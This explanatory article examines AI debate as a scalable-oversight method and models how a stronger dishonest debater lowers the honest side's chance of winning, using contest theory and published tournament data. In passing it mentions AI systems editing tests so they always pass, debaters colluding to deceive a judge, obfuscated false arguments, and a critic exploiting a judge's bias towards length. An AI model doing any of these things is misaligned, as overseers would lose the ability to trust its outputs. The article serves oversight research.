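# Does debate between AI systems still find the truth when the dishonest side is stronger?

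## Debate as oversight, and where unequal strength comes from

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Proponents hope that the honest side, which argues for the correct answer, will usually beat the dishonest side, which argues for an incorrect one. Most of the theory and most of the experiments since then assume that the two debaters are equally capable, and it is much less clear what happens when the dishonest side is stronger.

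The need for something like debate comes from how developers train AI systems. A judge rates a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works as long as the judge can tell good outputs from bad ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person five to fifteen days. A supervisor cannot redo that work for every answer, and may not be able to assess the agent's own justification either. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback in such cases scalable oversight. Poor supervision already causes problems on a smaller scale. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes AI systems in slightly misconfigured training that edited a program's tests to always pass instead of solving the problem.

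*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second system could supply what the judge lacks. The debate is a zero-sum game in which both debaters see the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then decides which debater said the most true and useful things.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow each reply, without having thought of the passport or known about the expedited service. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that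 would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

The method rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The idea is that a lie has to fit with everything around it. In an informal game they played, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who is honest, says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has to invent an alternative, so he says it is a blade of grass, and Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below. Each new lie gives her another claim to attack, and under the rules she needs to refute only one of his points. If the conjecture holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. In experiments, however, one side is usually assigned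 the wrong answer to test whether honesty wins.

Irving and colleagues said that whether the conjecture is true in a given setting is an empirical question. Their one machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine false labels succeeded. Both debaters used the same search program, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move.

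The 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues relies on debaters "approximately matched in strength", because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. It therefore suggests self-play, in which two copies of one model debate each other. The paper also compares debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score. The paper adds that an amateur can estimate which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game. The result of a game is evidence about the position when the players are equally strong, but mostly evidence about the players when one is far better. Likewise, a debate verdict could reflect which answer is right or which debater is stronger.

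### The judge gap and the strength gap

Two inequalities are easy to confuse. The judge gap is how much more capable or better informed the debaters are than the judge, and the strength gap is how much more capable one debater is than the other. In the vacation example, there is a judge gap if both debaters know the passport rules and the traveller does not. There is a strength gap if Alice knows about the passport deadline and Bob has never heard of expedited service, in which case Alaska wins whether or not it is the better trip.

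Most experiments have studied the judge gap. To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The consultant usually argues for the correct answer half the time and for an incorrect one the other half. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read and had them argue over a comprehension question about it. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%.

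Those models were from the GPT-4 generation, and later results are more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but on tasks with no hidden text it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it produced. Against this stronger baseline, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,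 2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not raise it. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

Other researchers train models by debate instead of only testing finished ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model both write solutions to mathematics problems and criticise them, with a weaker model as judge. Trained against the judge alone, the model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

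In all five cases the same model argued both sides whenever the experimenters measured how well the judge did:

| Experiment | Both debaters | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Copies of one model, with access to the story | People and AI models, without the story |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 (main runs) | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Four models, from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself |
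| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | One model per pairing, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro | A weaker model, such as Gemini 3 Flash |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | People, and models from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |

In this field, a gap between players can mean a gap between the judge and the debaters rather than between the two debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study games between "capability-mismatched players" and report that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 Elo points. Elo ratings are skill scores, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. A 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. In their debate game, the weaker player is the judge and the debaters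 together are the stronger player, so the 51.7% figure concerns the gap between judge and debaters.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which different models argued against each other (cross-play) to rate how persuasive each of 20 debaters was. They then went back to self-play to measure judges' accuracy.

Consultancy is effectively a debate in which one side has no strength at all, so it gives a first hint of what a strength gap might do. When Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from the change. When they made both debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate. A debate between unequal sides falls somewhere between those two arrangements, and neither result shows how large the gap can get before having an opponent stops helping the judge.

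### How one debater comes to be stronger

The simplest cause of unequal strength is that each side uses a different model. In the tournament just described, the choice of underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than any of the techniques for improving its arguments. Outside the laboratory, opposing parties will often use their own systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, so that a campaign or lobbying firm prevails over rivals with stronger cases. A developer might also pair unrelated models on purpose, as a precaution against a risk that Engels and colleagues point out: advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Doing so would give up the equal strength that self-play provides.

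Two copies of one model can also have unequal computing budgets if one gets more time to think or more attempts at each argument. Even with equal budgets, the dishonest side can have the easier task. It can use an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many steps that the honest side cannot find the error, even though it knows the argument is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this a major obstacle for earlier work on debate, because the dishonest argument takes much less computation to produce than to refute. The 2018 conjecture fails for such questions, and a liar with no more computing power than its opponent is effectively the stronger side. Some theorists have designed protocols meant to remove that advantage.

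One role may be easier to learn than the other, even when a single model plays both. The clearest case comes from the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues in 2026, where the two players had identical weights. In early runs, they did not limit the length of critiques, and the judge was biased towards longer text. The critic's output grew, and the critic was soon winning on almost all prompts, which must have included many where the solution was correct. Learning to criticise honestly was harder. In a separate experiment that used the true answers to reward critics, the model learned to convince the judge, but slowly.

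Speaking order can also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a significant bias towards the second speaker when debaters take turns. Experimenters can remove this bias by having both sides write at the same time or by running each debate in both orders. The paper also reports that models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe, an effect that is harder to remove. It helps the honest side when the model's belief is correct, but it helps the dishonest side when the model is mistaken, which is when a supervisor most needs the debate to work.

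*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) observes that much experimental work has used debaters who differ only in who speaks first, and recommends giving them different roles. One debater proposes a solution and defends it, while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. This may well be a better use of two models, but using the same weights for both then no longer guarantees an even match.

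The last cause of unequal strength is a difference in the models' ages. Developers tend to trust a model they have studied for a while more than one they have just trained. Engels and colleagues analyse a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Kenton and colleagues likewise expect that a previous-generation model could judge the training of its successor. In both schemes, the older model is the judge. But a developer who suspects that two copies of the new model would cover for each other has a reason to make the older one a debater, which would then have to refute a stronger model. Earlier research, as Elasky and colleagues recount, found that larger models produce outputs that are harder to criticise and are also better critics themselves, so the older model would be at a disadvantage in both respects.

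A strength gap can favour the honest side, which is little cause for worry. A debate between an older model and a newer one is troubling because the newer model is more capable and there is less reason to trust it.

### Arguing as a contest

Economists had a theory of unequal competition decades before AI debate. They define a contest as a competition in which each side spends effort it cannot recover to raise its chance of winning a prize. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, list applications including litigation, political campaigns and sports, and explain that "effort" means anything the contestants spend, including money, time and manpower.

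For a language model, effort is computation. The simplest way for a debater to use more of it is to reason longer in private before making its statement, which takes more tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A debater can also sample several versions of an argument. Khan and colleagues had debaters write up to sixteen and used another model to select the most persuasive one. A debater can also search, trying out possible replies and counter-replies before choosing a move, as the debaters did in the 2018 experiment with digits. Effort is different from strength. A stronger model produces a better argument from the same number of tokens, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given quality. Contest theory can describe the strength gap as a difference in how much computation each side needs to produce an argument of the same quality.

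The theory can also take the truth into account. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) model two parties who present evidence to a court. The verdict depends on the facts, the court's biases and the resources each party spends. Even the party with the truth on its side has to spend something to find its evidence. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) come closest to the problem of unequal debaters in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*. They define a just outcome as one in which the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's real fault, and conclude that whether a lawsuit ends justly depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault.

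Contest theory fits debate between AI systems imperfectly. A litigant weighs the legal bill against the chance of winning, but a language model has nothing to weigh unless the people running it limit its budget or penalise it in training, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026 for critiques that ran over a word limit. This matters for the discouragement effect, one of the theory's best-known predictions, which says that when a contest is too uneven, the weaker side spends less and the stronger side can then spend less too. A model that just follows an instruction to argue may not show this effect. The court in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model also doesn't consider who produced the evidence or why, whereas a judge who knows that one debater is stronger could allow for it. Even for people, the theory is only a rough guide, since they often spend more in laboratory contests than it predicts.

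Economists have also usually studied contests designed for goals other than finding the truth. Strong golfers play with handicaps and favourite horses carry extra weight to make the competition more exciting. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) survey such measures in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, and mostly assume a designer who wants as much total effort as possible. Someone running a debate wants the correct answer to win, and should be content with a dull, one-sided exchange if it produces that result.

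## A contest model: truth's advantage against the stronger side's

Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying, published the standard model of a contest in 1980. Two players bid for a political favour, and both pay their bids, win or lose. A higher bid improves a player's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) gives the formula Tullock suggested, in which a player who spends x against an opponent who spends y wins with probability x^r / (x^r + y^r). Economists call a rule like this a contest success function, which *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) defines as a mapping from contestants' efforts to their chances of winning.

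The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. When r = 1, the contest works like a raffle, and a player who buys twice as many tickets as the opponent has odds of 2 to 1. Spending twice as much gives odds of 4 to 1 when r = 2, but only about 1.4 to 1 when r = 0.5. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder always wins.

Only spending matters in Tullock's formula, so a model of debate has to add the truth and the strength gap. Let x be the amount of argument the honest side produces and y the amount the dishonest side produces, counted in units of equal quality. The honest side then wins with probability

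p = θx^r / (θx^r + y^r)

Equivalently, the honest side's odds of winning are θ(x/y)^r. If the truth advantage θ is 2, the honest debater wins two out of three debates against an equally skilled opponent who argues equally hard. Irving and colleagues conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which in this notation means that θ is greater than 1.

The dishonest side needs one unit of computation to produce a unit of argument, and the honest side needs k units, where k is the strength gap. With k = 3, the honest side has to generate three times as many tokens to make an equally good case. Both sides value winning at V units of computation. If a developer trained debaters with a reward for winning and a small penalty for every token, V would be the reward divided by the penalty.

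### How hard each side argues

Suppose the honest side argues 1% harder. Its odds rise by about r%, which raises its chance of winning by r·p(1−p) percentage points. If the dishonest side argues 1% harder instead, the honest side's chance falls by the same amount, so an extra 1% of effort is worth the same to both. Each side keeps adding effort until the next 1% costs as much as it brings in, and 1% more effort costs 1% of whatever that side already spends. Since the gains are equal, the two sides end up spending the same amount:

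kx = y = r·p(1−p)·V

But the honest side gets only 1/k as much argument for its spending. Putting x/y = 1/k into the odds gives

p = θ / (θ + k^r)

So truth wins more often than not exactly when θ is greater than k^r.

Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, solve this game in slightly different notation. Their players have equal costs and differ only in their "effectiveness parameters", which sum to one. In equilibrium both players spend the same amount, a result they trace to a 1959 paper by H. D. Mills. Each player wins with a probability equal to its parameter. Measuring the honest side's effort by its cost turns the debate model into theirs, with θ/(θ + k^r) as the honest side's parameter. The mathematics is therefore well established, but applying it to AI debaters is an extrapolation, since Häfner and Nöldeke had lobbying and similar contests in mind.

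Take a truth advantage of θ = 2 and a liar three times as strong, k = 3:

| Decisiveness, r | k^r | Honest side's chance of winning, p | Each side's spending, as a share of V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 | 3.74 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The honest side is a slight favourite in the top row and a clear underdog in the bottom row, even though the truth and the two debaters are the same in both. The two sides break even at r ≈ 0.63. When the debaters are equally strong, k^r is 1 for every r, so the honest side wins two times out of three in every row. Decisiveness then affects how much effort the debaters make but not how often the truth wins. A judge who responds too strongly to effort therefore does no visible harm until one debater is stronger, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from self-play to unequal debaters.

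### When this equilibrium exists

A side would rather spend nothing than spend more than it expects to win, and this limits how decisive the contest can be. The honest side's expected winnings minus its spending are p[1 − r(1−p)]V, which is negative if r(1−p) is greater than 1. That is the relevant limit when the dishonest side is the favourite. When the honest side is the favourite, the dishonest side is the one that might do better to give up, so rp must not exceed 1. Häfner and Nöldeke proved that the equilibrium exists, and is the only one in which neither side randomises, exactly when r times the favourite's chance of winning is at most 1. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, had already established a necessary and sufficient condition for players who value the prize differently.

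The more lopsided the contest, the lower the r at which the formula stops applying. When the two players have even chances, it holds up to r = 2. For θ = 2 and k = 3, it holds only up to r ≈ 1.42, where the honest side's chance of winning has fallen to about 0.30.

Beyond the limit, the effort given by the formula would outweigh the underdog's expected winnings, so the underdog would rather drop out. But if it were certain to drop out, the favourite could win with almost no effort, and the underdog would then have a reason to come back. No fixed pair of efforts is stable, so the sides have to randomise. If effort comes in whole units up to some maximum, as tokens do, a theorem of John Nash guarantees that an equilibrium with randomised efforts exists, even for unequal players, but the simple expression for p no longer applies.

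Baye and colleagues worked out the case of equal players, which had confused economists for some time. At r = 3, the formula has each player spend three quarters of the prize, for a total of 150% of it. Millner and Pratt tested this in the laboratory in 1989 with a prize of $8. At r = 1, where the formula is valid, it predicts that each player will spend $2, and subjects spent $2.24 on average. At r = 3, it predicts $6, but subjects spent $3.34. Baye and colleagues proved that the players' total expected spending cannot exceed the prize in any equilibrium, randomised or not, and showed that the laboratory results were consistent with the randomised equilibrium. The gap at r = 3 therefore came mostly from using the formula outside its range. Because the subjects were equally matched, the experiment provides little evidence about how an underdog behaves.

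### The same formula in Elo points

Experimenters usually report the strength of debaters as Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent has a chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of winning, which means odds of 10^(D/400). This is the contest formula on a logarithmic scale. Define the truth advantage in points as A = 400·log₁₀ θ, and the strength gap in points as G = 400·r·log₁₀ k. Then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((G − A)/400))

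and the honest side is the favourite exactly when A is larger than G. In the example, θ = 2 is worth about 120 points. A threefold strength gap is worth 95 points at r = 0.5, 191 at r = 1 and 229 at r = 1.2. The honest side is therefore 25 points ahead in the first case, 70 behind in the second and 109 behind in the third, which gives the same three probabilities as before.

The rating scale is useful in practice because an experimenter can estimate G from wins and losses. G combines k and r, which nobody can observe directly in a debate between language models. Each model has to argue for the correct answer equally often, or the ratings will include some of the truth advantage.

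Separating the truth advantage, A, from the strength gap, G, requires running the same pair of models twice, with their sides swapped the second time. A single matchup is not enough, because a 40% win rate for the honest side could mean equal debaters with A below 1, or a large A against a much stronger liar. In the example at r = 1, the weaker model wins 40% of the time when it is honest, a deficit of 70 points. The stronger model wins 86% of the time when it is honest, a lead of 311 points. The average of −70 and 311 is the truth advantage, 120 points, and half the distance between them is the strength gap, 191 points.

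Averaged over both arrangements, the honest side wins 63% of the time, compared with 67% when the debaters are equally strong. So in this model, a strength gap that is equally likely to help either side reduces accuracy only a little. But for a developer who pairs a trusted older model with a newer one, the relevant figure is the honest side's 40% win rate when it is weaker.

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gives a rough idea of how large a truth advantage can be. When k = 1, the honest side's odds of winning equal θ, so its 88.9% win rate implies θ ≈ 8, or about 360 Elo points. On that estimate, at r = 1, the honest side would win at least half of its debates against a liar up to eight times as strong. But this was a toy task in which the honest side could point directly at the evidence, and there is no reason to expect the same θ for a long research argument.

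### Where θ and r come from

So far we have taken θ and r as given. Economists who study litigation have tried to derive them from how a court decides, and have found that both are more complicated than they look.

Hirshleifer and Osborne used the version closest to the debate model. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write it with the defendant's degree of fault, F, as the weight on the plaintiff's effort and 1 − F as the weight on the defendant's. For a plaintiff in the right, the truth advantage is then F/(1 − F), so if the defendant is two-thirds at fault, θ = 2. Under Hirshleifer and Osborne's standard of justice, the plaintiff's success should then be 67%. If each unit of legal argument costs the plaintiff three times as much as it costs the defendant, success falls to 40% at r = 1. The standard suits lawsuits, where fault can be partial and a court can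 award part of a claim. It is too lenient for a debate over a question with one correct answer, where a 67% success rate means the judge accepts the wrong answer a third of the time.

*Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz, 1988) models how a judge decides a case. Each side's legal spending produces arguments, with diminishing returns. The judge adds the merits of the case to the plaintiff's arguments, compares the total with the defendant's arguments, and finds for the side that seems stronger. Unpredictable factors, such as the judge's background, also affect the decision. If arguments grow with the logarithm of spending and the random factors follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal), the result is the contest formula, with a truth advantage equal to the exponential of the merits. Elo ratings fit this formula neatly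 because they also add up advantages and pass the sum through a logistic curve.

Katz points out that the merits can favour a plaintiff who is still the underdog. In the debate model, this happens when θ lies between 1 and k^r. He also proved, without assuming this formula, that raising one side's costs lowers its chance of winning, even after the opponent adjusts its spending. The proof assumes only that returns diminish and that small random disturbances are more common than large ones. The conclusion that a strength gap hurts the weaker side is therefore better supported than any of the numbers.

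Skaperdas and Vaidya derive a similar formula from a court that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

- The court starts with some prior odds that the defendant is guilty.
- It multiplies them by the ratio of the strength of the two sides' evidence, raised to a power that measures how sensitive the court is to evidence. A further factor allows for bias in how it weighs the two sides.
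- The strength of each side's evidence is a truth factor, larger for the side that is right, times an increasing function of the resources that side spends.
- The court then finds the defendant guilty with a probability equal to its updated belief.

They justify raising the ratio to a power with psychological experiments, in which people's sense of brightness or loudness follows a power law.

In this derivation, θ reflects the judge's prior belief and bias as well as the truth. If the truth makes the honest side's evidence twice as strong, but the judge starts out thinking the wrong answer twice as likely as the right one, the two effects cancel and θ is 1. This matters for scalable oversight because the questions on which a judge's first impression is wrong are the ones where the judge needs help.

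An AI judge typically picks the answer it finds more probable, rather than choosing at random in proportion to its belief. Skaperdas and Vaidya consider this case too. If the two sides know the judge's prior, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, adjusted for each side's advantages. If they think every prior is equally likely, the smooth formula applies again, but the randomness now comes from the debaters' uncertainty about the judge rather than from the judge's behaviour.

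The two derivations also imply a limit, which neither paper states, on how much a noisier or less sensitive judge can help the honest side. In Katz's model, a judge with more random noise responds less to both effort and the merits, so θ falls along with r. Doubling the noise turns θ = 2 and r = 1 into θ = 1.41 and r = 0.5, which raises the honest side's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.45. If θ stayed at 2, as in the worked example, the chance would rise to 0.54. More noise can bring the chance of the side that is behind closer to 0.5, but never above it. The same holds for a less sensitive court in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model if the court has no prior leaning or bias. To make the honest side the favourite, something has to make the judge respond less to effort without making it respond less to the truth.

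### Where the assumptions may fail

The ratio formula is partly a convenience. Economists have derived it from a few reasonable-sounding axioms, including homogeneity, which requires that multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor leaves the chances of winning unchanged. But as Yu notes, these proofs work only for contests with at least three contestants, and counterexamples exist for two, so the axioms don't establish the formula for a two-sided debate.

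Skaperdas and Vaidya derive a different formula for situations where spending gives a side a chance of finding a piece of evidence. In its simplest form, a side's probability of winning is one half plus a constant times the difference between the two sides' chances of finding evidence. These chances cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much a debater can gain from being stronger. Suppose that a question has only a few relevant facts and that even the weaker debater finds nearly all the evidence for its side. Extra strength then helps the liar very little, and the side with the truth stays ahead. Questions with a short list of checkable facts may be closer to this model than to Tullock's raffle, but open-ended arguments probably are not, because a stronger debater can always think of something more to say.

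The model treats θ as a property of the question and the judge, fixed before the debaters start. If both debaters improve by the same factor, x/y stays the same, and so should p. But Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. The model can explain this only if θ rose with skill, which is evidence against treating θ as fixed.

It is unclear which side's skill raised truth's advantage, θ, because both debaters were copies of one model. If the honest side's skill is what counts, a weak honest debater argues less effectively and also gains less from being right. For example, if θ is 2 between equals but is divided by the square root of k otherwise, the honest side's chance of winning at k = 3 and r = 0.5 would be 0.40 instead of 0.54. No experiment has established this relationship, but it shows how a θ measured in self-play could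 make debate look safer than it is.

θ also doesn't have to be greater than 1. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention asbestos lawsuits, in which plaintiffs struggle to prove that exposure caused their illness even when it did. In AI debate, obfuscated arguments can similarly push θ below 1, which makes the honest side more likely to lose even against an equally strong opponent.

The derivation of how many tokens each side uses assumes that debaters weigh tokens against a prize, which language models may not do. But the formula for p requires only that both sides use the same number, which an experimenter can arrange by giving them equal token budgets. If both use their whole budget, the honest side still gets 1/k as much argument as the liar, and its chance of winning is still θ/(θ + k^r). The condition on r is also no longer needed, because neither side can choose to stay out of the debate. If the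 budgets differ, the honest side's odds are multiplied by the ratio of its budget to the liar's, raised to the power r.

The model also gives both sides the same prize. This holds in a zero-sum game, where one debater's reward is the other's loss, but it may not hold if the dishonest model has a further interest in people acting on its answer. Katz shows that only the ratio of stakes to costs affects how much argument a side produces, so doubling the prize's value to one side has the same effect as halving that side's costs. If a dishonest debater is three times as strong and the prize is worth twice as much to it, it acts like one that is six times as strong with equal stakes. With θ = 2 and r = 1, the honest side's chance of winning falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

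**Arguments that interact.** In the basic formula, the honest side's arguments count for it and the liar's count against it, and that is all. Real debaters use each other's mistakes. In the passport example from 2018, each reply gets its force from what the other debater has just said. Osório and Luppi build this into their model of litigation. A fraction a of the plaintiff's arguments is sound, and the defendant can exploit the rest. The same goes for a fraction b of the defendant's. With the honest side as plaintiff and r = 1, its chance of winning is

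p = [ax + (1 − b)y] / (x + y)

which always lies between 1 − b and a. However much the liar spends, the flaws in its own case guarantee the honest side some chance of winning.

If we add a strength gap to their model and both sides again spend equal amounts, the honest side wins with probability [a + (1 − b)k]/(1 + k), which can be compared with θ/(θ + k^r). If 90% of the honest side's argument is sound (a = 0.9) and 60% of the liar's is (b = 0.6), the honest side wins 65% of the time between equals. Against a liar three times as strong, it still wins 52.5% of the time, whereas the basic formula, with θ set to give the same 65% between equals, predicts 38%. The honest side is more likely to win than lose as long as k is below (a − ½)/(b − ½), which is 4 here. Its chance of winning stays above 40% however strong the liar is.

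This is the most hopeful of the variations, and it captures much of what the 2018 proposal expected from debate, but it depends on the honest side finding the flaws. Osório and Luppi treat the soundness of each side's arguments as fixed and assume that the opponent exploits whatever is unsound. A weaker debater may miss a flaw that a stronger one would catch. With an obfuscated argument, the honest side cannot exploit the flaw at all, so b is effectively close to 1. If b equals 1 and a is still 0.9, the honest side wins only 45% of debates against an equal and 22.5% against a liar three times as strong.

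## What happens when language models of unequal strength debate

Much of the evidence on unequal AI debaters comes from a tournament that Khan and colleagues held in December 2023 to rank debaters by persuasiveness. They later published the result of every match. These results show how often a weak debater beats a strong one, and we can use them to calculate an upper limit on how often the weak debater wins when it argues the honest side.

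### The tournament

The 20 entrants were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Versions of the same model differed in how much computation went into each argument. Some used best-of-N sampling, in which the model wrote N candidate arguments and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive one. Other entrants revised a draft after a second model criticised it. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, so best-of-N sampling selected arguments that the judge was likely to rate as persuasive.

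Each match covered 291 of the reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. On each question, one entrant defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, then they swapped sides and debated it again. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program showed the judge which quotes were genuine. Each entrant played four matches, for a total of 40. The organisers used Swiss pairing, which matches players with similar records, so most matches were close and only a few were lopsided.

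Khan and colleagues gave each entrant an overall Elo rating, then rated it separately for arguing for the correct answer and for the incorrect answer. Entrants had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer. The difference between an entrant's two ratings is the truth advantage A from the contest model when that entrant debates a copy of itself. This difference was larger for the more persuasive entrants, so getting better at debating helped an entrant more when it argued for the correct answer than when it argued for the incorrect one.

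The organisers measured judges' accuracy by having each entrant debate a copy of itself on 400 new questions, so any improvement to the dishonest debater also improved its opponent. The finding in the paper's title, that accuracy rises with the debaters' skill, therefore applies only to self-play. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines accuracy in the same way.

An analysis of the judges' mistakes suggests why the honest side's skill matters so much. In the main experiment with human judges, people made 953 judgments and got 161 wrong, including 12% of the debates. The researchers read the transcripts of all the failures and noted what had gone wrong, often finding more than one cause:

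| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| The honest debater used its evidence poorly | 67% |
| The honest debater did not properly answer its opponent | 26% |
| The correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |

The honest debater often failed to quote a passage in the story that proved the correct answer or refuted the liar. Both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, one of the two strongest entrants in the tournament. A weaker model would presumably miss more of these passages. In self-play, the weaker debaters invented and repeated more quotes than GPT-4-Turbo, whose quotes were mostly genuine.

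### Training one side or both

Khan and colleagues suggest that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate because ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. The wrong side therefore had more room to improve when the models were optimised for persuasion. If so, the honest side could do badly in a debate where only the liar is optimised this way.

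A weakness of the consultancy result is that the AI judge's accuracy was low (54%) largely because it rarely rejected the consultant's answer. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge accepted that answer about 90% of the time. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that accepts 90% of their answers can be right at most 60% of the time, however good the consultants are.

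Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, dealt with this by training a better-calibrated judge. They also trained the debaters, which were Llama models, on self-play debates, whereas the 2023 tournament had only selected among a finished model's outputs. Judges were again more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win, but not when consultants had been trained to persuade. So the contrast between debate and consultancy does not depend on a gullible judge. But self-play training improves the honest and the dishonest debater together, so this result also applies to debaters of equal strength, not to a stronger dishonest one.

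### A weak honest debater against a strong liar

The published table gives one win rate for each of the 40 matches, averaged over the debates in which the debater was honest and those in which it was dishonest. The paper defines win rate this way, and the near-even matches confirm it. For example, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling won 50.5% of its debates against the same model with best-of-32. If the best-of-16 debater had always been honest, its win rate would have been closer to 75.6%, the judges' accuracy when two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated.

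The most relevant match paired GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) with GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32). GPT-3.5-Turbo won 18.1% overall, which is the average of its win rates when honest and when dishonest. Since its dishonest win rate cannot be below zero, it won at most 36.2% of the debates in which it was honest. This limit is an inference from the published average, but it requires no assumptions about how debates work.

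In four of the 40 matches, the same calculation makes the weaker side an underdog even when it was honest. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts, which gives two more limits for each match:

| Weaker side | Stronger side | Weaker side's overall win rate (GPT-4-Turbo judge) | Most it can have won when honest: GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
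| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | 18.1% | 36% | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 2 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 plus critiques | 17.1% | 34% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, one sample | Claude 2.1 with critiques | 13.5% | 27% | 43% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, one sample | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | 22.6% | 45% | 54% | 71% |

(The "best of 2" entrant may have been a version that revised its drafts, since the paper labels it differently in its list of entrants.)

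Weaker judges responded less to differences in skill, so the weaker debater won more often overall, and the limit rose with its win rate. The higher limits therefore don't mean that the honest side did better with these judges. They were also less accurate when two copies of one model debated. The contest model predicts both effects for a noisier judge, whose verdicts depend less on effort and on the truth. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the table no longer shows which side was the favourite when the weaker debater was honest.

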